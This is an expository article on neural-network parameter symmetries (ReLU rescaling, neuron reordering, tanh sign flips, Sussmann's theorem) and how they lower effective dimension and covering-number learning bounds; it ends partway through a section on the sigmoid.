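# Neuron symmetries and the effective dimension of a neural network's learned features

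## Neurons, parameters and settings that compute the same function

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks of the same shape can have quite different parameters and still give the same output on every input. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. A parameter change that preserves the output on every input is called a parameter symmetry. Some parameter symmetries come in continuous families, which leave the network with fewer degrees of freedom than its parameter count suggests. Others only produce duplicates and don't reduce the degrees of freedom. The effective dimension of a network is its parameter count minus the degrees of freedom removed by the continuous symmetries. Estimates of how many examples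 a network needs depend on this dimension.

### The two-layer network

The simplest case has one layer of m hidden neurons between the input and the output. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of them, adds a constant, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation) and multiplies by one more weight:

a·σ(w·x + b)

The vector w holds the neuron's d incoming weights, b is its bias and a is its outgoing weight. The whole expression is the neuron's feature, the function of x that this one neuron contributes to the output. The network adds the features up, usually with a constant c at the end:

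f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c

"Feature" has looser uses in machine learning, where it can mean a pattern in the data or a direction in a hidden layer. The narrow sense is that of Xodarev (2026), in *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*, which takes the map from (w, b, a) to the function a·σ(w·x + b) as its starting point. (Xodarev averages the features instead of adding them, which makes no difference to the symmetries.)

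Each neuron has d incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, for a total of d + 2 parameters. A network with m neurons has m(d + 2) + 1 parameters, so one with 100 neurons and 10 inputs has 1,201. The function it computes may vary in fewer than 1,201 independent ways, because different parameter settings can compute the same function.

This count is too high for some activations. With ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, multiplying a neuron's w and b by any positive number and dividing its a by the same number leaves the feature unchanged. One parameter per neuron is therefore redundant, and 1,101 is the better count. With tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, reversing the signs of w, b and a together also leaves the feature unchanged, but this redundancy does not lower the count from 1,201.

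### Symmetries, orbits and the quotient

A symmetry, in the strict sense, is an invertible transformation of the parameters that leaves f(x) unchanged for every x. These symmetries form a group, because performing two in a row or undoing one gives another symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), also lists weaker kinds that preserve only the training loss or only the outputs on one batch of data, but counting functions requires the strict kind.

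The orbit of a parameter setting is the set of all settings reached by applying the symmetries in the group to it. Every setting in an orbit computes the same function, so the orbit can be treated as a single point, and the space of these points is the quotient. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses the name "neuromanifold" for a closely related space, which merges all settings that compute the same function, whether or not a known symmetry relates them. The two spaces agree where the known symmetries relate every pair of settings that compute the same function.

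An example in the plane illustrates what happened to the two neurons above. Suppose each parameter setting is a point in the plane, and the function depends only on the point's distance from the origin. Rotations about the origin are then symmetries, and the orbit of a point is a circle. The radius determines the function, so the quotient is a half-line, which has one dimension instead of two. Now suppose the only symmetry is reflection across a vertical line. The orbit of a point is then the point and its mirror image. Keeping one point from each pair leaves half of the plane, which is still two-dimensional.

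In general, the dimension of the quotient is the dimension of the parameter space minus the dimension of the orbit. From a point on the circle, a small step along the circle leaves the function unchanged and a small step outward changes it, so one of the two directions is redundant. A point with a mirror image has no redundant direction, because the mirror image is too far away to reach in a small step, and every small step changes the function. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, derive this for two-layer networks without biases. The derivative of the network's function with respect to its parameters is zero along the orbit and, at what they call regular settings, zero in no other direction.

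The subtraction rule applies to regular points, which are the typical ones. In the plane, it fails at the origin, which rotation does not move, so the origin's orbit is a single point. Networks also have exceptional settings. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output, and if two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Such settings have zero volume in parameter space. But training does not pick parameters at random, and Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, argues that it may well favour these settings because they amount to simpler networks.

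### Why a learning guarantee depends on dimension

A learning guarantee bounds how badly a trained network will do on new examples, given that it did well on n old ones. Among very many candidate functions, a poor one may fit the n examples by luck, so the first step is to count the candidates. There are infinitely many, but functions that differ by less than some small ε are nearly interchangeable, so one can count balls of functions instead. A ball of radius ε around a function g contains every function that stays within ε of g on all inputs. The covering number N is the smallest number of such balls that covers the whole class of candidates.

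Suppose the class has D parameters, each between −1 and 1, and that shifting all of them by at most δ each changes the output by at most Lδ, for some constant L. Then a grid with about L/ε values per parameter is fine enough that every parameter setting has a grid point whose output is within ε of its own. The grid has about (L/ε)^D points so, ignoring the constant L, the covering number N is about (1/ε)^D, and its logarithm, the metric entropy, is about D log(1/ε).

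The second job is to rule out luck. Take squared error, and a candidate whose true error exceeds that of the best function by t. Under fairly standard conditions the probability that this candidate looks at least as good as the best one on n examples shrinks like e^(−knt), where k is a constant. With N candidates, the probability that any of the bad ones slips through is at most N·e^(−knt), and this becomes small once t is larger than about (log N)/n. Setting ε to 1/n, so that the grid itself costs next to nothing, gives an excess error of order

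D log n / n

and D is the number of free parameters that actually change the function. In the ReLU example, going from 1,201 to 1,101 lowers the leading term by about 8 percent.

The same calculation shows that a finite symmetry reduces the number of balls much less than a continuous one does. With ε = 0.01, covering two parameters takes about 10,000 balls. The mirror symmetry reduces this to 5,000, and the rotation reduces it to 100. The error depends on the logarithm of the number of balls. An orbit of K copies subtracts log K from that logarithm however fine the grid is, while a lost dimension subtracts log(1/ε), which keeps growing as n grows and ε shrinks.

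*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) turns this sketch into theorems for ReLU networks. For regression with Gaussian noise, its lower bound matches its upper bound up to a factor of log n. The sketch relies on the favourable behaviour of squared error. For general losses, the paper's bound scales with the square root of D/n, again ignoring logarithms, so a percentage reduction in D lowers the bound by roughly half that percentage.

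### Reordering neurons and changing one neuron

The network's output is a sum over its m hidden neurons, so the neurons can be arranged in any of m! orders without changing the output. This permutation symmetry exists for every activation function, provided that all neurons in the layer share it. In a deeper network, each hidden layer can be reordered separately, so the total number of arrangements is the product of the numbers for each layer. This total can be very large, but it is finite, so reordering never removes a dimension.

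Unlike reordering, a single-neuron symmetry changes the w, b and a of one neuron and leaves that neuron's feature unchanged. Whether a neuron has any such symmetry depends entirely on σ, as the ReLU and tanh cases show. Reordering only changes the features' positions in the list, so it gives no information about σ or the features themselves. Xodarev's setup describes a wide network by the distribution of its neurons over the (d + 2)-dimensional space of single-neuron parameters. A distribution has no order, so the only symmetries left are those that act within that space, one neuron at a time.

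Most ReLU networks have both discrete and continuous symmetries. The orbit of a typical setting consists of m! separate sheets, each of dimension m, one for every order of the neurons. The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) guesses that networks in general have a similar structure, with many copies of one continuous set of equivalent weights, related by permutation and perhaps reflection. For tanh networks, each sheet is a single point. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, count H! orders and 2^H combinations of signs for H neurons, which gives 3.7 billion equivalent settings for ten neurons. The natural logarithm of that number is only 22. Ten ReLU neurons instead lose ten dimensions, which contributes 46 on the same logarithmic scale at ε = 0.01 and 92 at ε = 0.0001, not counting their reorderings.

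Other coincidences fit neither description because they involve several neurons together. Ramakrishnan gives one for ReLU, based on the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Reversing the signs of a neuron's w and b while keeping a changes its feature by a linear function of the input, which normally changes the output. But if several neurons reverse at once and their linear parts cancel, only a constant is left, and the network's final constant can absorb it. Ramakrishnan's example has three neurons on two inputs, with incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all with outgoing weight 1. The incoming weights sum to zero, so all three neurons can reverse together. This redundancy depends on the weights happening to cancel. Ramakrishnan proves that there is a dense set of two-layer ReLU settings (a set with members arbitrarily close to any setting) where rescaling and reordering are the only redundancy.

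### From duplicate weights to a field of study

Exchanging two hidden neurons in a network leaves the function it computes unchanged. With tanh neurons, so does reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights. In a 1990 paper on the algebraic structure of feedforward network weight spaces, Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether these two operations account for all the weight settings that compute the same function. Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that they do for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, as long as no neuron can be removed without changing the output.

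Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, then worked out the group that the exchanges and sign flips generate. They showed that a wedge or cone filling a tiny fraction of weight space contains settings for every function the network can compute. They also found that all copies of an optimal setting lie on one sphere, because swapping a vector's entries or changing their signs does not alter its length.

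Reed and Marks doubt that searching only one cone helps much, though they cite a small test in which it cut the search time of simulated annealing, a randomised search method, by about half. They see no benefit for gradient descent, because the landscape has the same shape in every cone, as the mirror image in the plane picture suggests, and pure gradient descent stays in the cone where it starts anyway.

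*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) proved that for tanh networks of any depth, complete knowledge of the output determines the architecture, the weights and the thresholds, "aside from technicalities". Others extended Sussmann's result to wider classes of activation. Results for ReLU networks came later, mostly from 2020 on, and were harder to obtain because the earlier complete classifications relied on analytic activations, which are smooth, while ReLU has a kink. By December 2025, when Zhao and colleagues published their survey, the known symmetries included those of normalization layers and of the attention layers in transformers, where a group of invertible matrices can act on the weights without changing the output.

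Much of this work is about whether the parameters can be recovered from the function. Answers to how much the redundancy should lower an error bound came later. Deng and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Guohao Shen, a member of their group, with introducing neuron reorderings into bounds on the covering number of fully connected networks. Shen's bound still had the full parameter count in its exponent.

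### Other meanings of effective dimension

Effective dimension in the symmetry sense is the parameter count minus the orbit dimension. It depends on the architecture and the activation, but not on the data or how training went.

Many authors use "effective dimension" differently. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses "effective dimensionality" for a quantity computed from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue λ of that matrix measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction, and that direction contributes λ/(λ + α) to the sum, where α is a positive constant. Sharply curved directions contribute nearly one and flat ones nearly zero, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data have determined. The paper points out that reparameterizing the network can change this sum. Two ReLU networks can therefore have different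 Hessian-based dimensions even if they compute the same function and lie on the same orbit.

Other versions start from the data. The same paper mentions work on kernel methods by Zhang (2005) and by Caponnetto and De Vito (2007), and a 2018 bound by Suzuki that uses the covariance of the functions at each hidden layer. Xodarev also uses an "effective input dimension", the number of input directions that the target function depends on. If the target is sin(x₁ + x₂) and there are a hundred inputs, that number is one for any activation.

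## Positive rescaling of ReLU neurons

ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), has a property that tanh lacks. For every positive number α,

σ(αz) = ασ(z)

because multiplying z by a positive number does not change its sign. If z is positive, both sides equal αz, and if z is negative, both are zero. Mathematicians call such a function positively homogeneous. Now multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weight by α. The feature becomes

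(a/α)·σ(αw·x + αb) = (a/α)·α·σ(w·x + b) = a·σ(w·x + b)

so it is the same function as before. Only positive factors work. With α = −1 the neuron would be on where it used to be off, on the other side of the boundary w·x + b = 0.

The neuron's orbit consists of the settings (αw, αb, a/α) for all positive α. As α grows, the vector (w, b) gets longer without changing direction, and a shrinks towards zero. The product of |a| and the length of (w, b) stays constant, so the orbit is one branch of a hyperbola, which extends to infinity at both ends. An active neuron has non-zero w and a, so each α gives a different point and the orbit is one-dimensional. Subtracting this dimension from the neuron's d + 2 parameters leaves d + 1.

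No further dimension is lost. The feature is zero on one side of the boundary, and on the other side it changes in proportion to the distance from the boundary. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) describes it by three quantities that rescaling doesn't change: the unit vector w/‖w‖ perpendicular to the boundary, the boundary's signed distance −b/‖w‖ from the origin, and the slope a‖w‖. A unit vector in d dimensions takes d − 1 numbers, so the three quantities take d + 1 in total. As long as the boundary passes through the region of inputs, changing any of these numbers changes the feature.

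### Hinges on a line

With one input, the boundary is a single point and the feature is a hinge, flat on one side and sloped on the other. For example, (w, b, a) = (2, −1, 3) gives the feature 3σ(2x − 1), which is zero up to x = 1/2 and then rises with slope 6. Halving w and b and doubling a gives (1, −1/2, 6), whose feature 6σ(x − 1/2) is the same hinge.

Three properties determine the hinge: the position of its kink, −b/w = 1/2; its slope, aw = 6; and its direction, which is to the right because w is positive. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (Sahs et al., 2020) uses these properties as coordinates in place of the weights. The direction has only two possible values, so it does not add a dimension, and the neuron's three parameters (a, w and b) give only two effective dimensions.

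Positive rescaling makes a large share of the parameters redundant when each neuron has only a few. *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models* (2022) studies a one-input network with n neurons and an extra linear term. The network has 3n + 2 parameters, but at most 2n + 2 numbers determine its function. These numbers don't need to include the direction each neuron's hinge faces, because reversing a hinge while keeping the change of slope at its kink only adds a straight line, which the linear term can offset.

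### Choosing one setting per orbit

Many calculations need a single representative of each orbit. A simple choice is to give (w, b) unit length by setting α = 1/‖(w, b)‖. The vector (w, b) then lies on the d-dimensional unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions, and the outgoing weight adds one more dimension, which again gives d + 1. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) normalises w alone. In the one-input example this gives (1, −1/2, 6), where the outgoing weight is the slope.

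Another choice is to make the incoming and outgoing lengths equal. Solving α‖(w, b)‖ = |a|/α gives

α = √(|a| / ‖(w, b)‖)

This representative also has the smallest sum of squared parameters on the orbit, so weight decay, which penalises that sum, favours it. The four settings below all give the hinge from the example.

| Setting | (w, b, a) | Length of (w, b) | Size of a | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
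| Original | (2, −1, 3) | 2.24 | 3 | 14 |
| Unit length for w | (1, −0.5, 6) | 1.12 | 6 | 37.25 |
| Unit length for (w, b) | (0.89, −0.45, 6.71) | 1 | 6.71 | 46 |
| Equal lengths | (2.32, −1.16, 2.59) | 2.59 | 2.59 | 13.4 |

In a deep network, a neuron's outgoing weights are also incoming weights of the next layer, so rescaling one neuron changes the incoming weights of the neurons it feeds. We can still give each neuron's incoming weights unit length by working from the input to the output, because each rescaling then affects only neurons that have not yet been normalised. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) uses this order for a similar normalisation. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, uses this kind of normalisation as a first step in comparing two networks, since networks that compute the same function can otherwise have quite different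 weights.

Making each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight norms equal takes more work, because balancing one layer unbalances the layers on either side. In *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) cycle through the layers, multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by the square root of the outgoing norm divided by the incoming norm. They leave biases out of the norms but rescale them along with the incoming weights. They prove that the cycle converges to the unique setting with the smallest overall norm on the orbit, provided every hidden neuron has at least one incoming and one outgoing connection.

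Networks on the same orbit compute the same function but can train differently, because their gradients differ. Stock and colleagues rebalanced an 18-layer image classifier after every training step. With batches of 32 images, this raised its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, from 66.2 to 69.7 percent. The results with a 50-layer network were unsatisfactory, so rebalancing doesn't reliably improve training.

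Other calculations also depend on the representative, sometimes unintentionally. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that a common method of estimating a network's uncertainty gives different answers at different points of one orbit. They correct this by first moving to a fixed representative. They define a family of representatives, ranging from normalised incoming weights through balanced weights to normalised outgoing weights, and use the data to choose among them.

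### Leaky ReLU and hard tanh

Leaky ReLU replaces the flat half of ReLU with a small slope s, a fixed number between 0 and 1, so it equals z for positive z and sz for negative z. Multiplying z by a positive α doesn't change its sign, so σ(αz) = ασ(z) still holds and the same argument applies. With s = 0.1, the settings (2, −1, 3) and (1, −1/2, 6) both give a line that bends at 1/2, with slope 0.6 to the left and 6 to the right. The activation fixes the ratio of the two slopes, so the ratio adds no parameter to the count.

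Hard tanh has two breakpoints instead of one. It equals z between −1 and 1, −1 below that range, and 1 above it. With one input, the feature is a ramp between two plateaus at heights −a and a. The ramp is 2/|w| long, since wx + b goes from −1 to 1 along it. For (w, b, a) = (2, −1, 3), the ramp runs from x = 0 to x = 1 and the plateaus are at −3 and 3. For (1, −1/2, 6), it runs from x = −1/2 to x = 3/2 and the plateaus are at −6 and 6. Both ramps have slope 6 and the same midpoint, but the functions are different. The length of the ramp determines |w| and the height of the plateaus determines |a|, so the weights can't be rescaled continuously without changing the feature.

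Deng and colleagues make the same point about piecewise-linear activations with several breakpoints in general. The distance between breakpoints sets a scale, and rescaling the incoming weights changes that distance as measured in the inputs. ReLU6, which is ReLU capped at 6, lacks the symmetry for this reason.

The symmetry comes back if the inputs reach only one of the breakpoints. Suppose that z = w·x + b never falls below −1. Then hard tanh satisfies

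σ(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z)

and the feature is the constant a minus a ReLU feature with incoming weights −w and bias 1 − b. One can rescale this ReLU feature as usual, by multiplying w and 1 − b by α and dividing a by α. The constant changes from a to a/α, but the network's final constant c can absorb the difference. For example, let x range from 1/2 to 2. The setting (2, −1, 3) then reaches only the breakpoint at z = 1. Taking α = 1/2 gives (1, 0, 6). Both features have slope 6 up to a kink at x = 1 and are flat afterwards, and they differ by exactly 3 throughout.

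Here α cannot exceed 2, because beyond that some inputs would reach the second breakpoint. The orbit is now only part of a curve, but it is still one-dimensional. Deng and colleagues prove that networks confined to one breakpoint in each layer get the same reduced exponent in their covering bound as ReLU networks. Despite this restriction, such networks can still approximate smooth functions at the best possible rate.

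### Counting the rescalable units in a deep network

In a deep fully connected network, a hidden neuron usually has many outgoing weights. Rescaling divides all of them by the same α, so each neuron still has one factor. A weight from neuron u to neuron v is multiplied by α_v, as an incoming weight of v, and divided by α_u, as an outgoing weight of u. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) writes each neuron's rescaling as a diagonal matrix acting on the full list of parameters, and these matrices generate the rescaling group.

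The rescaling factors are independent. If a combination of factors leaves every parameter unchanged, then each first-layer neuron with a non-zero incoming weight must have α = 1, because the inputs are not rescaled. The same argument then applies to each later hidden layer in turn. The orbit of a typical parameter setting therefore has dimension H, the number of hidden neurons. With one hidden layer of m neurons, this leaves m(d + 1) + 1 dimensions, which is 1,101 in the earlier example.

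A convolutional layer, which processes images, has only one rescaling factor per channel. Each channel applies one small filter with one bias at every position of the image. The positions share these weights, so rescaling the channel at one position rescales it at all of them. A layer with 32 channels on a 32 × 32 grid produces 32,768 numbers but contributes only 32 to H. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, preserves this symmetry because multiplying all the values by a positive factor multiplies the largest by the same factor.

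Deng and colleagues trained a fully connected classifier of handwritten digits with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 neurons, which gives H = 1,536 and 1,333,770 parameters in total. Their convolutional classifier, with 32, 64 and 128 channels, has H = 224 and 113,738 parameters. Rescaling symmetry removes about one parameter in 870 from the first network and about one in 510 from the second. It removes one parameter per neuron, however many weights the neuron has, so the fraction is small in any wide network.

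Residual networks contain shortcuts that carry the input of a block past two layers and add it to their result:

output = h + σ(K₂ ⋆ σ(K₁ ⋆ h + b₁) + b₂)

Here h is the block's input, K₁ and K₂ are the filters of two convolutions, and ⋆ stands for convolution. The channels between the two convolutions, called inner channels, can be rescaled as before, by scaling up K₁ and b₁ for a channel and scaling down the matching part of K₂. But an output channel is a sum of two terms, so multiplying it by α means multiplying both terms by α. The term h has no weight of its own to adjust, so the output channel must have the same factor as the corresponding input channel.

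Under this rule, all the shortcuts in a stack of such blocks share one set of factors. Deng and colleagues therefore count the channels of ordinary layers and the inner channels of residual blocks, but not the blocks' output channels. For example, an initial convolution with 8 channels followed by three blocks with 8, 12 and 8 inner channels has H = 8 + (8 + 12 + 8) = 36. The blocks' 24 output channels are not counted because they share the factors of the initial convolution. If the first block took the raw input instead, those 8 shared factors would no longer be free, because the input cannot be rescaled.

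This is true only if the shortcut is a plain copy. Some residual networks instead put a small trainable convolution on the shortcut. Its weights can compensate for any mismatch between input and output scales, so every output channel again has its own scaling factor. The rebalancing method of Stock and colleagues works only with shortcuts of this kind.

### Are there other symmetries?

It is easy to check that rescaling and reordering neurons preserve the network's function, but much harder to prove that no other symmetries exist. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) lists the existence and number of parameter symmetries as open questions. Deng and colleagues partly answer these questions with a completeness theorem for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations and at least two channels in every hidden layer.

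Suppose a map T sends every parameter setting θ to a setting T(θ) that gives the same output on all inputs in some region containing a ball. If T is quasianalytic, then it is a permutation of channels combined with positive rescalings. The permutation is the same for every θ, but the rescaling factors may vary with θ, so a factor such as α = 1 + b² is allowed.

Quasianalyticity is a strong form of smoothness that generalises real-analyticity. A real-analytic function, such as a polynomial or a sine, equals its Taylor series near every point, so its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. Having derivatives of every order is not enough for this. For example, the function that equals e^(−1/t) for positive t and zero for all other t has derivatives of every order, all of them zero at t = 0, yet it is not the zero function. In a quasianalytic class, the derivatives at one point do determine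 the function, even though its Taylor series may fail to converge. A function in the class that is zero on a small ball is therefore zero everywhere.

Deng and colleagues take their definition from Bierstone and Milman's *Resolution of singularities in Denjoy-Carleman classes* (2004). The standard examples limit how fast derivatives can grow. The strictest limit gives exactly the real-analytic functions (*Lifting quasianalytic mappings over invariants*, 2010). Looser limits give larger classes, which include functions with divergent Taylor series (*Toric resolution of singularities in a certain class of C^∞ functions*, 2012). The theorem therefore covers every symmetry that can be written with polynomials, exponentials and similar formulas, as long as the formula is defined at every parameter setting.

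The theorem would be false for ReLU if it assumed only smoothness instead of quasianalyticity. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1. A neuron with w near 0 and b near −3 is then off for every input, so its outgoing weight has no effect. Let T add φ(w, b) to that outgoing weight, where φ is a smooth bump that is positive close to (0, −3) and zero elsewhere. T is smooth and never changes the output, but it is neither a rescaling nor a permutation. T is not quasianalytic, because φ is zero on a large region but not everywhere, so the theorem does not apply to it.

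The proof uses the fact that the output is a polynomial in the parameters as long as no neuron switches on or off. Each path through the network contributes the product of the weights along it. Deng and colleagues show that applying T enough times leaves all these products unchanged. With one hidden layer, the products for a neuron are aw₁, …, aw_d and ab. If they all stay the same, the repeated map must have multiplied w and b by a common factor and divided a by it, which is a rescaling once the factor is shown to be positive. The rest of the proof finds the permutation in T by comparing where the two networks have kinks.

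The theorem is about maps defined on the whole parameter space, so it does not rule out extra redundancy at particular parameter settings. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes one source of it. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a neuron in the next layer whose incoming weights and bias are all positive is always on and acts as a linear function. If a layer has two such neurons, one can mix them slightly and undo the mixing in the following layer. By the paper's formula, this adds four dimensions of redundancy beyond rescaling, provided that the layers before and after have more than two neurons each. If signs are random, a neuron with four incoming weights and a bias has a 1 in 32 chance of having all five positive. With a hundred incoming weights the chance is negligible, so this redundancy should matter mainly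 in narrow networks.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that a network can have redundancy beyond rescaling and reordering even when no neuron can be removed, and that this can happen throughout an open region of parameter space. But it also proves that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons per hidden layer has an open region where rescaling and reordering are the only redundancy. In that region, the number of independent ways the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons.

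## Sign flips and centred reflections

A tanh neuron cannot be rescaled, but it can reverse all its signs. Tanh is an odd function, which means that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Changing (w, b, a) to (−w, −b, −a) therefore gives

−a·tanh(−w·x − b) = a·tanh(w·x + b)

which is the same feature as before. For example, (2, −1, 3) and (−2, 1, −3) both give 3 tanh(2x − 1), a curve that rises from −3 to 3 with its midpoint at x = 1/2. Hard tanh and softsign, z/(1 + |z|), are odd too and have the same symmetry. An even activation, such as the bell curve e^(−z²), satisfies σ(−z) = σ(z). In that case the outgoing weight keeps its sign, and the flip goes from (w, b, a) to (−w, −b, a).

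Flipping twice restores the original setting, so the flip gives an active neuron an orbit of two points. In the example, the two points are about 7.5 apart, and no path of equivalent settings joins them. The orbit has dimension zero, so the flip removes none of the d + 2 dimensions.

### Counting the copies

A typical tanh network with m neurons has 2^m · m! copies of itself in parameter space, because there are 2^m choices of sign and m! orders for the neurons. Two neurons give 8 copies, and a hundred give about 10^188.

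This count assumes all the copies are different points. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, check when that is true. Suppose some combination of flips and reorderings leaves every parameter unchanged. If it moves one neuron into another's place, the two must have the same incoming weights and bias, up to a sign. If it flips a neuron without moving any, that neuron's incoming weights w must satisfy w = −w, so w is zero. In a network with no such matching pairs and no neurons with zero incoming weights, every combination except doing nothing gives a new point.

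Farrugia-Roberts picks one symmetric copy of a one-input network by flipping neurons so that every incoming weight is positive, then sorting them by incoming weight and breaking ties by bias. Rüger and Ossen (1997) earlier used the sign and size of the bias instead. Both methods restrict the parameters to a region without fixing any of them. By contrast, scaling a ReLU neuron's (w, b) to unit length removes one parameter. Choosing the signs lowers the metric entropy by only log 2 per neuron.

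### Sussmann's theorem

Sussmann's 1992 theorem says that a typical tanh network has no other equivalents. It applies to irreducible networks, which meet three conditions:

- every neuron has a non-zero w
- every neuron has a non-zero a
- no two neurons have the same (w, b), or exactly opposite ones

If any condition fails, a network with one fewer neuron can compute the same function. A neuron with w = 0 contributes a constant, which the output bias can absorb, and a neuron with a = 0 contributes nothing. Two neurons with opposite incoming weights and biases merge into one, because a₁tanh(z) + a₂tanh(−z) = (a₁ − a₂)tanh(z). Sussmann also proved the converse, that no smaller tanh network computes the same function as an irreducible one. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of neurons, and flips and reorderings turn one into the other.

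Unlike Deng and colleagues' theorem for ReLU, Sussmann's theorem applies to each parameter setting separately, so it rules out extra redundancy at every irreducible one.

Complex numbers help to explain why the theorem is true. Tanh is finite at every real number, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±πi/2, ±3πi/2 and so on, which are its poles. With one input, the poles of tanh(wx + b) closest to the real line are at

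x = −b/w ± πi/(2|w|)

The poles of tanh(2x − 1) nearest the real line are 1/2 ± πi/4. For any feature tanh(wx + b) with w ≠ 0, the real part of the nearest poles is the midpoint of the curve, and their distance from the real line determines |w|. Together these determine w and b up to changing the sign of both. A ReLU feature has only a kink, whose position gives −b/w but does not determine |w|.

Suppose that two irreducible one-input networks compute the same function. Their difference is zero, so merging every pair of neurons, one from each network, whose (w, b) agree up to sign leaves a sum of tanh features that equals a constant. If any feature still has a non-zero outgoing weight, then among the remaining features with the same midpoint, the one with the largest |w| has a pole closer to that midpoint than any of the others. No other remaining feature has a pole there, so the sum is infinite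 at that point and cannot be constant. Every neuron must therefore cancel against one in the other network whose (w, b) and outgoing weight are the same up to a shared sign. With several inputs, the argument works along a straight line through the input space, chosen so that different neurons stay different on it.

Bioli and colleagues point out that the two networks only need to agree on some open region, however small, because tanh is real-analytic. Hard tanh lacks this property, which is why it can be rescaled when the inputs reach only one of its breakpoints.

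Fefferman and Markel's proof for deeper networks also relies on singularities. It needs extra conditions: the biases must be non-zero and differ in absolute value, the weights must be non-zero, and the ratios between certain weights must not equal any integer fraction with a denominator up to a certain limit. They wrote that it would be interesting to find minimal conditions. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) took up that question and settled which tanh networks are determined up to sign changes, for both layered and more general feed-forward architectures.

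A theorem like Sussmann's requires more than an odd or even activation. The sine is odd, but sin(z) + sin(z + 2π/3) + sin(z + 4π/3) = 0, so three sine neurons can cancel although no two of them are equal up to sign. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, describe an extension by Kůrková and Kainen that covers every odd or even activation for which all cancellations break down into cancellations between pairs of neurons.

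### Why no dimension is lost

A finite number of copies does not prove that every parameter counts. The function x³ takes each value once, yet its derivative is zero at x = 0, so a small step from there does not change its value to first order. The corresponding test for a network is whether its Fisher information matrix is singular. For regression with Gaussian noise, each entry of this matrix is, up to a constant factor, the average over inputs of the product of two derivatives of the output, each with respect to one parameter. The matrix is singular if there is a direction in parameter space along which the output has zero derivative for every input.

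For a tanh neuron with z = w·x + b, the derivatives are:

- tanh(z), with respect to a
- a(1 − tanh²z), with respect to b
- a·x_k(1 − tanh²z), with respect to the k-th incoming weight

The derivative with respect to the output constant c is 1. A direction with zero derivative exists only if some nontrivial linear combination of these derivatives, taken over all neurons, is zero everywhere.

Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, states that for a network of sigmoid neurons, the matrix is singular exactly when the network breaks one of the three irreducibility conditions, provided that the inputs have a continuous density that is positive everywhere. The paper sketches a proof, which again uses poles, and the full proof followed in 1996. The result carries over to tanh because a linear change of parameters turns a sigmoid network into a tanh network. The tanh network with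 100 neurons and 10 inputs therefore has 1,201 dimensions at every irreducible setting, while the ReLU network of the same size has at most 1,101.

In November 2026, Bioli and colleagues strengthened this by proving that the functions computed by irreducible tanh networks form a smooth manifold whose dimension is the full parameter count. Fukumizu's result covers small changes from one setting, so it does not rule out that very distant settings compute almost the same function. Bioli and colleagues show that if the outputs approach those of an irreducible network with the same number of neurons, the parameters must stay bounded. Parameters can grow without bound while the outputs converge to other functions. For example, as b grows, e^(2b)(tanh(x + b) − 1) approaches −2e^(−2x) on any bounded interval, but no finite tanh network computes this exponential.

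With one input and one output, the manifold has m + 1 separate pieces, one for each possible number of neurons with a positive product aw. A flip reverses the signs of both a and w, so it doesn't change the product, and changing the product's sign continuously would require a or w to pass through zero. With two or more inputs, w can rotate to −w without passing through zero, so the manifold is connected.

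These theorems rule out an exact loss of dimension, but directions can still be nearly redundant. Near zero, tanh(z) is close to z, so shrinking a neuron's small incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing weight by the same factor barely changes its contribution. For inputs between −1 and 1, the settings (0.1, 0, 10) and (0.05, 0, 20) give features that differ by at most 0.0025. Telling them apart from noisy data could take a great many examples.

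### The sigmoid and its constant

The sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. It is not odd, but it satisfies s(−z) = 1 − s(z). Changing (w, b, a) to (−w, −b, −a) now gives

−a·s(−z) = a·s(z) − a

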